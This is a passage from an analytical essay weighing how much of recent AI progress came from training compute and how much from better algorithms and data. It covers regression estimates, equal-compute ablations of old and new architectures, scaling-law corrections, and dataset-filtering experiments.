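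At the frontier, compute grew far more than that. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with about 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an estimated 10^27.6. The ratio is about 5,000, or 3.7 powers of ten, and 3.7 × 0.79 is 2.9, so compute contributed about four times as much in log-odds as shared progress did. The paper also makes this calculation for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15 percent, Google's Flan-UL2 at the start and Nvidia's Minitron 4B at the end.

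| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 percent: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's score on the test rose from 30 to 85 percent, and compute alone accounts for more than all of that improvement. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

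Mertens and colleagues summarize the frontier result as 80 to 90 percent due to compute. That figure refers to a single model's score, of which they attribute 77 percent to compute in the first period and 88 percent in the last. This share depends on the chosen starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change between two models is easier to interpret. Comparing only the 5,000-fold growth in compute with the 7.5-fold shared gain puts compute's share at 81 percent on a logarithmic scale.

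The result is the opposite for small models, where compute fell and better methods made up the difference, about half of it from shared progress and half from the developer's own. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the remainder to imitate the original, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. Much of the 50-fold saving therefore reflects the earlier training of the larger model.

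Companies also differed widely in efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, and about 47 percent is not explained by any factor in the analysis. This is compatible with the result for the best models, because most of the 809 are small, and at similar budgets the details of training and fine-tuning matter a great deal.

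### How solid the 5,000-fold comparison is

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of text it was trained on, so the 5,000-fold figure depends on outside estimates, which Mertens and colleagues describe as quite uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best recent model in the analysis. The growth in compute fell from 5,000-fold to about 80-fold, and the contribution of compute fell from 2.9 to 1.5, still about twice that of shared progress.

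Even the 80-fold estimate looks too high. It uses a training compute figure of about 6×10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from applying the 6ND formula to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so its actual training compute was about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, only four times that of Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase adds about 0.5, while the model's score rose by 1.8. Compute therefore explains roughly a quarter of the improvement. This estimate is rough because correcting the compute figures for every sparse model in the data would also change the 0.79 slope. If GPT-4.5 is also a mixture of experts, the figure of 5,000 may be too high for the same reason.

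The estimate of shared progress is also unstable. All of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among only the 122 models from major developers, the gain was about twofold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. But for the larger half of those models, which are the closest to the frontier, tenfold more compute added only 0.47 and shared progress added 0.80. By the same conversion, that is a gain of about 50-fold. With these numbers, 5,000-fold growth in compute contributes 1.7 and shared progress 0.8, so compute still contributes more, but about twice as much instead of four times.

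MMLU-Pro is only one test, mostly of academic knowledge, which bigger models are especially good at learning. In a repeat of the analysis on hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread between models within a company rose to 186-fold, although compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier. Companies can raise their mathematics scores by training models for such problems, as some apparently did.

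The analysis excludes almost all reasoning models. It leaves out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because its data do not capture the compute a model uses while answering. With these models included, frontier progress was less dependent on scale, but scale was still the most important factor. The formula 6ND also has no separate term for reinforcement learning, so if a company used a lot of compute to train a model for reasoning, the equation would attribute most of the benefit to better technology and understate the importance of compute. Excluding the models has the opposite effect, since it removes a new method that worked very well.

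The omission increasingly matters because the data end in March 2025, and nearly all leading models since then have been reasoning models. In the Epoch AI guide from February 2026, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore applies to an earlier period, when companies improved their best models mainly by making them bigger.

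### When budgets depend on the quality of the methods

Training compute has grown so steadily that a model's release date is a good predictor of how much compute it used. If every developer used exactly five times more compute each year, the date and the logarithm of compute would rise together, and it would be impossible to separate their effects. The estimates are possible only because some models depart from this trend, many of them small models released late. Conclusions about the largest models therefore depend partly on efficiency gains seen in small ones.

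Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a different problem, which more data would not solve. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. But some developers have better methods than others, and they decide how much to spend after seeing how well their methods work.

The error can go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, the formula attributes their whole advantage to the data. This overstates the value of data, so a year of algorithmic progress looks equivalent to less additional data than it should. If a developer with excellent methods instead collects less data because it can beat its rivals without more, the formula understates the value of data and overstates the rate of algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations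 with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in a case of the first kind and 93 percent in a case of the second.

Some evidence supports the second kind. In experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed, the exponent b in the scaling law is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from published models. The yearly rate of progress for data is q/b, so if b is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Applying the same correction to the whole 22,000-fold gain would leave only about a threefold gain over nine years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two numbers could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

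I would not replace 22,000 with three on this evidence, but the gap shows how little the published record can settle.

 Whitfill's own recommendation is to rely more on experiments, in which researchers can set the compute and the method independently.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, where the developer had used the same methods and data. Multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 units on their scale. The best models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute would explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a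 year.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from something other than training compute. This is a much larger share than Mertens and colleagues found, and the data include reasoning models. But the estimate of compute's effect comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family alone would imply fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

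### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The term "algorithmic progress" refers to two different quantities. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model a developer can train with the largest available budget. Catch-up progress is how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls. Unlike a developer at the frontier, one that is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs and knows in advance that its goal is achievable.

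In the Epoch AI guide, Ho's best guess is that training efficiency at the frontier improves about tenfold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho has doubts about such a high rate because it would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better data and methods that gain more at larger scale explain much of the discrepancy. At the low end, Gundlach estimates an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

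Official and academic summaries fall between these figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithms improve twofold to sixfold a year and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. At that rate, compute accounts for 70 percent of the gain in effective compute if algorithms improve twofold a year, 47 percent if they improve sixfold, and 41 percent at Ho's tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates conservatively that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It attributes a factor of 1.5 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to higher investment, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for algorithms and makes compute's share 57 percent.

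Estimates of catch-up progress vary even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published one of the highest. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about 60-fold a year, or halves every two months. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then uses the slope of a line through them to measure how fast the required compute fell. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of these slopes.

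Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual release can change it drastically. In the Epoch AI guide, Ho cites GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in one month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post thought 60-fold was too high, but also thought threefold was too low for catch-up, because estimates from pretraining ignore distillation and everything developers do after pretraining.

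Prices provide another measure of catch-up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given benchmark score has fallen fivefold to tenfold a year. Some of the decline comes from competition and cheaper chips. When the paper restricts the data to open models, which many companies can offer, and removes the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the estimate of 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8) for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

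| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, updated | Training to a given loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training to a given capability, best models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI guide | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Training to match an older model | 60× | Not given here |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running a model at a given science score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

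Several of these estimates are close to threefold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three together: the eight-month halving from Ho and colleagues, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold fall in adjusted prices. The first measures the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, and the last measures the price of running a finished model. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for much longer, which takes more training compute. The two rates could easily have been different, so their agreement adds little support to either.

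The frontier estimates, which are the relevant ones for the accounting claim, put compute's share between about two fifths and four fifths. Compute was probably the largest single contributor up to early 2025, but the estimates do not show that it contributed most of the gain. The claim also counts better data and engineering as scaled inputs, while these estimates group better data with new algorithms. A skeptic could therefore accept Ho's estimate of tenfold a year and still be right if most of that gain came from better data.

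## Experiments that retrain old designs at equal compute

Some researchers have rebuilt old designs and trained them alongside newer ones, which shows more directly what each change was worth.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had about 10,000 weights, learned from 7,291 images and misread 102 of 2,007 test images. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 test images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

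Karpathy then added newer methods while keeping the number of training images the same. A loss function designed for choosing among ten classes, together with AdamW (a variant of Adam), reduced the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel reduced them to 43. Finally, he added a simpler rule for each unit's output and dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The network then made 32 errors, about 60 percent fewer than at the start. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989.

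More data helped too. With about seven times as many images, the network made 54 errors using the old methods and 24 with the new methods added. But the run that added only data processed five million images, about thirty times as many as the original run, and would have taken the 1989 workstation three months. The new methods alone removed more errors with about an eighth of that compute.

Better methods therefore helped this network more than a larger dataset did, which counts against the accounting claim. But the largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which is an easy way to make more data. Karpathy also ran out of improvements quickly. A miniature Vision Transformer did worse than the convolutional network, and he noted that many later inventions, such as residual connections, only become relevant in much larger models. He concluded that a time traveler to 1989 would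 soon have needed a bigger computer.

### Putting old parts back into a Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran similar tests on language models. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retuned the learning rate each time. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 200, so all of these models were very weak.

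| Newer component | What it does | Older version | Gain from the newer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Normalization after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Adapts the step size for each weight | SGD with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
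| SwiGLU | Provides the nonlinear step in each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the learning rate during training | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The researchers built an older Transformer with the 2017 versions of everything in the table except the optimizer. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern design should be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted figure was 21.7 and the measured figure was 7.9.

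Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other. A modern car with a Ford Model T's engine might run worse than a Model T did, so that comparison would overestimate the value of modern engines. Ablations can therefore exaggerate each invention's contribution, as can histories that multiply the gains reported in separate papers. Gundlach and colleagues found that later comparisons usually report smaller gains than the papers that introduced the methods, so using the original figures adds to the exaggeration.

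For small models, these results favor the accounting claim. Years of work on the Transformer's details produced a gain of a third, and replacing the LSTM with a Transformer produced about a sixfold gain.

### Why the LSTM falls further behind

Next they trained the LSTM, the older Transformer and the modern Transformer at a range of sizes on filtered web text. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the irreducible loss. What remained, the reducible loss, closely followed a power law in training compute C:

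| Design | Reducible loss | Reduction from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 14 percent |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 19 percent |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 19 percent |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the modern one's advantage stays roughly constant. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind.

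A short derivation shows how fast. Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) when trained with compute C, and the new method has a reducible loss of bK^(−β) when trained with compute K. The two losses are equal when

K = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

C/K = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C without limit. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain.

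The measured gaps fit this formula. At a loss of 5.3, the gain was 7.9. Lowering the loss to about 4.4 takes roughly 100 times more compute for the LSTM but only 27 times more for the Transformer, so the gain should grow by a factor of about 3.6, to about 28. In the experiments it grew to 29. If the curves continue to the scale at which Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, the gain would reach 77.

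Most earlier studies found that the Transformer scales better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the LSTM falls behind because it makes less use of text further back, and Droppo and Elibol found a steeper scaling curve for Transformers in speech models in 2021. But in 2022 Bansal and colleagues compared several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer parts, and found that they benefited from additional data at nearly the same rate.

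Changing the optimizer made little difference to the slope. With careful settings, SGD stayed a constant factor behind AdamW, though it was less stable.

### How the 2020 scaling rule became expensive

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curves, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Under the Chinchilla law, both grow at about the same rate. To test this law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla saw four times as much data and performed better.

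Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much the correction helps without training any models, by assuming DeepMind's formula for the loss is correct and using it to compare the two ways of dividing the compute budget. With 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule recommends about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the corrected rule, with the constants they use, recommends about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The reducible loss is about 0.43 under the 2020 rule and 0.31 under the corrected one. A model trained under the corrected rule could match the 2020 rule's loss with about a seventh of the compute.

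The saving grows with scale, from almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules give nearly the same model size, to about 3.4-fold at 10^22. It keeps growing because the 2020 rule leads to increasingly oversized models. The error therefore wasted little compute in the original experiments but much more in large training runs planned with the rule.

Later researchers traced the error to details of those experiments. The models were small, the parameter counts left out the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, and every run used the same warm-up period for the learning rate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that two-layer Transformers reading only 100 tokens at a time are enough to reproduce much of the disagreement between the two rules.

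### A total that depends on the starting point

The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper combines these pieces into a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. Both are well below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, though within a factor of seven. In the latest total, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows the 2020 rule contributes a factor of about 350, and correcting the rule contributes about 3.6. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the 1.33-fold gain from newer components and an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which the researchers took from other studies.

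The total also depends on which old method serves as the reference. If a company invented nothing after 2017 and trained the same Transformer with about four times more compute each year, its methods would show no improvement over a 2017 Transformer. They would still appear to improve every year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM would need an increasingly large multiple of the company's compute to match the Transformer's performance. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this apparent improvement is about 63 percent a year for a fixed Transformer design with a mixture of experts.

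The measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore be high even without new ideas. A high rate is also weak evidence that next year's methods will get better results from today's compute budget.

### Small models and a long extrapolation

The curves were fitted to runs of up to roughly 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP, but the 2023 total applies to models of about 10^22, so small errors in the exponents can produce large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case, so the ranking of the innovations is considerably more reliable than the total.

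The models also differ from larger ones in how their parameters are distributed. In the model used for the ablations, the vocabulary table stores 64 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which takes up about 3.2 million of the model's 3.6 million parameters. The components under test affected only the small remainder. The 2020 scaling rule was wrong partly because of vocabulary tables in small models, which is some reason to be cautious about extrapolating from small models again.

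The LSTM's settings could matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues based them on work by Melis and colleagues, who had shown in 2017 how much careful tuning helps an LSTM. They then found that turning dropout off reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Judging by the LSTM's own curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times more compute, which is as large as the entire gap to the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3. They acknowledge that a better search for settings at every size might narrow the gap or change its slope, and that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

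They chose a plain LSTM with one layer because a two-layer version did worse. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, got a very different result with a modernized LSTM called xLSTM. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Llama 2-style Transformer at every compute budget they tested, across almost five orders of magnitude. Like an LSTM, xLSTM keeps a memory of fixed size, but it can process a whole training text in parallel, and it alternates its memory layers with Transformer-style feedforward layers. Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, are affiliated with NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

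This shows that a running memory was not in itself what limited the plain LSTM. But xLSTM uses many things that researchers learned after 2012, some of them from Transformers, so we can't infer from this result what an LSTM from 2012 could have achieved.

The experiments may also understate the Transformer's advantage. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, but the Transformer is particularly good at using distant text. Counting FLOP also doesn't account for the time an LSTM loses by processing tokens in order, which leaves much of a modern chip idle. Finally, the 2023 budget of about 10^22 FLOP comes from a trend line through notable models. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B that year took nearly 10^24 FLOP, and at that scale the same curves imply a much larger gain.

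The paper defines C as the compute of the older method, but its totals match the fitted curves only if C is the compute of the newer one. An LSTM, the older method here, would need about 1,300 times more compute to match an older Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer can match it with about 220 times less. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the paper's stated definition gives the smaller figure.

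### Compute gains in disguise?

A skeptic can take these results as support for the accounting claim. MIT FutureTech's summary of its own paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may come from growing compute rather than from many incremental innovations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out the consequence from the paper's first version, which found a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations would have produced only a 155-fold gain, or half as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

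But 155-fold is still a lot, and most of it comes from the Transformer. Critics can also argue that the missing half depended on the new design as much as on the compute.

On the fitted curves, effective compute, measured in LSTM compute, rises about 1.3-billion-fold between an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP and an older Transformer trained with 10^22. The larger budget alone would have contributed a factor of a million, which is 66 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Changing the design alone, at the original budget, would have contributed about 14-fold, or 12 to 13 percent. The remaining factor of about 93 appears only when both change, so the credit for it is open to dispute. Compute's share of the total gain ranges from about two thirds, if all of that factor is credited to the Transformer, to 87 percent, if all of it is credited to compute.

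Compute contributed more than architecture on either reading, at least in this comparison. That supports the accounting claim, but the Transformer still mattered substantially. If the LSTM's curve held at large scale, an LSTM trained with the 3.8×10^25 FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3 405B would only match a Transformer trained with about 2×10^22. That is less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3, so more compute alone would have produced a model weaker than one from 2020. Training such an LSTM would also be impractical, because its step-by-step processing could not keep thousands of chips busy.

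Beren Millidge offers a general version of this reply in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). Millidge thinks architecture research mainly serves to remove the obstacles that stop a larger model from being better, while granting that some of it fits the common picture of trying random changes until the loss falls a little. Two such obstacles held back the LSTM. Its memory has a fixed size, however long the text is. And during training, the correction signal shrinks as it passes backward through many steps, which makes connections between distant words hard to learn. Attention removes both obstacles because each position can draw directly on every earlier one.

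Depth raises a similar problem. In a plain stack, each layer multiplies the signal, so it tends to explode or vanish. Residual connections make each layer add to a shared running total instead, which lets much deeper networks learn. Normalizing the numbers that attention compares is another example. Millidge says this has little effect on a small model's loss but is vital for stable training at large scale. If so, an ablation on a model with 3.6 million parameters would show almost no benefit from it.

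Millidge describes obstacles as inefficiencies that start small and compound with scale, rather than as hard limits. Removing one should therefore help a little in small tests and more as compute grows, much as the Transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' runs. This account is persuasive for the LSTM, where experiments support it. For most of the other components, Millidge gives a mechanism but no measured gains. The older and modern Transformers also had nearly identical slopes, which is some evidence that several of the newer parts did little to help scaling within the tested range.

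Architecture is also only one requirement for scaling to work. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge lists four more: a training objective that keeps rewarding better predictions, data with enough learnable detail, an optimizer that remains stable, and software that can run the training across many chips. In this view, more spending brings predictable gains only once developers have met all five, which would explain why researchers did not discover scaling much earlier. Three of the five, though, are data, engineering and the choice of what to predict, so a skeptic could accept nearly the whole list and point out that much of it already counts as a scaled input under the accounting claim.

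The experiments provide less evidence about the discovery claim, because they test finished methods without showing how anyone found them. But Forethought points out that a method whose gain grows with compute becomes easier to notice as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, a gain no experimenter could miss. More compute can thus reduce the skill needed to recognize a good idea, though somebody still has to try it.

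### Newer methods whose gains grow

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a mixture of experts gives at most a twofold gain at any scale, but later work suggests that this is too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, across more than 300 trained models. The gain grew as a power law with compute, and also depended on how few of its parameters a model used for each token. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, built to check the prediction, was more than seven times as efficient as its dense equivalent. Forethought cites another study that found a 20-fold gain with only 10^20 FLOP. The gain grows in both studies, though its size differs.

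Replacing the assumed factor of two with seven would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold, much closer to Ho and colleagues' figure. Nearly all of the total would then depend on scale. Whether that helps the skeptic is also debatable, because a mixture of experts is another design that makes a large budget more useful. It lets a model store far more information without calculating with all of it at every step.

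Researchers are still finding methods of this kind. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer that starts shallow and becomes deeper partway through training. They drew on evidence that networks learn simple patterns first and complex ones later, so leaving out the extra layers early saves compute when those layers are least useful. For a fair comparison, they found the best settings for each design separately. The growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2×10^21. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25.

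Here a hypothesis about learning led to a better method, which counts slightly against the discovery claim. But the gain is small compared with the LSTM-to-Transformer gap, and it increases much more slowly. Chen and colleagues report that their largest growing model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of language tests while using about one-twentieth of the compute. Growth accounts for only a factor of 1.8 of that saving, which is the growing model's advantage over a standard Transformer on the same budget. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from other changes since 2020, including changes in the training data.

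## Experiments that separate better data from better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every design on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the gain from better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge had proposed measuring it by training an old and a new design on both an old and a new dataset, all with the same compute. Millidge expected most of the gain to come from the datasets. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment of this kind.

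### Old and new recipes on old and new text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one public training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to find the best one. They tuned the learning rate for the older recipes and used the published settings for OLMo-2.

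Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different datasets, because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a newer recipe or dataset reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain.

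Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and dataset once each, at about 3×10^18 FLOP. A sum of one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A better dataset therefore helped old and new recipes by roughly the same number of points, and they conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

If the compute savings simply multiplied, changing both the recipe and the dataset would give a 44-fold gain. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, only slightly more than the gain from data alone. A possible reason is that very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, so below some budget no dataset or recipe makes much difference. Taken at face value, the new recipe added a factor of only 1.25 on top of the new dataset, while the new dataset added a factor of 4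 on top of the new recipe. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made gives data about 72 percent of the credit.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from earlier in the year, makes a rough guess close to this. It considers nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing instead of $43,000. The post suggests that better data might account for a factor of 8 of that saving and better learning algorithms for a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and faster code making up the rest.

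### What the experiment could not see

The runs were tiny, with a budget of 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that budget suits a model of roughly 300 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens, so most of the models could train without repeating text whichever dataset they used. The 12-fold gain therefore reflects better text rather than more of it. A large model would have run out of new text in OpenWebText early in training.

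Small runs also miss much of the benefit of model research. Patel and Han think its main contribution was probably to make larger budgets usable, and Millidge argues much the same about architecture. They also say their error bars understate the uncertainty about model gains, because they had limited resources to tune each recipe. Their estimate of the combined gain from data and models, 1.57-fold a year, is also well below the threefold or more in most published estimates.

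The choice of test mattered a great deal. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, although the Pile is newer and much larger. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, while OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English. The order might well have been reversed on a programming test.

Millidge also worries about benchmark gains in general. Qwen3, a Chinese open model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but scores far higher, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to training data full of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares the gain to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child coached for an exam will outscore an equally able child who has never seen one, but may be worse at everything the exam leaves out.

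### How curators choose a filter

OpenWebText relied on people for quality control, since it consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with enough upvotes. Later datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and use software to select the text. One program extracts the readable text from each page's code, simple rules remove spam, and another program deletes duplicates. In the newest datasets, a trained classifier then scores every remaining document, and the curators keep only the highest-scoring ones.

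Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested these steps one at a time. They fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, so that only the data differed, and ran 416 experiments on text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Better text extraction alone raised the average score on 22 tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where random guessing earns zero and perfect answers earn 100. They then compared ways of selecting documents, using models with 1.4 billion parameters:

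| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are most likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Pages a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Simple word-pair classifier | 30.2 |

The most successful method was the crudest of the learned ones. It uses only words and pairs of neighboring words, and is trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. Its success depended on the choice of good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training text.

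This is good evidence for the discovery claim. Nobody had a theory that predicted the Reddit forum would beat Wikipedia, and people's sense of good writing was a poor guide. The researchers found this out by training models and comparing their scores.

A standard Transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on the resulting dataset plus some code and mathematics, scored 64 percent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times the compute. To check whether the dataset contained the test, Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions they could find in it and repeated a smaller training run. The score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. Copied questions therefore do not explain the dataset's advantage, but the check can't rule out the milder coaching that Millidge describes, because the classifier had learned to select text that explains and answers.

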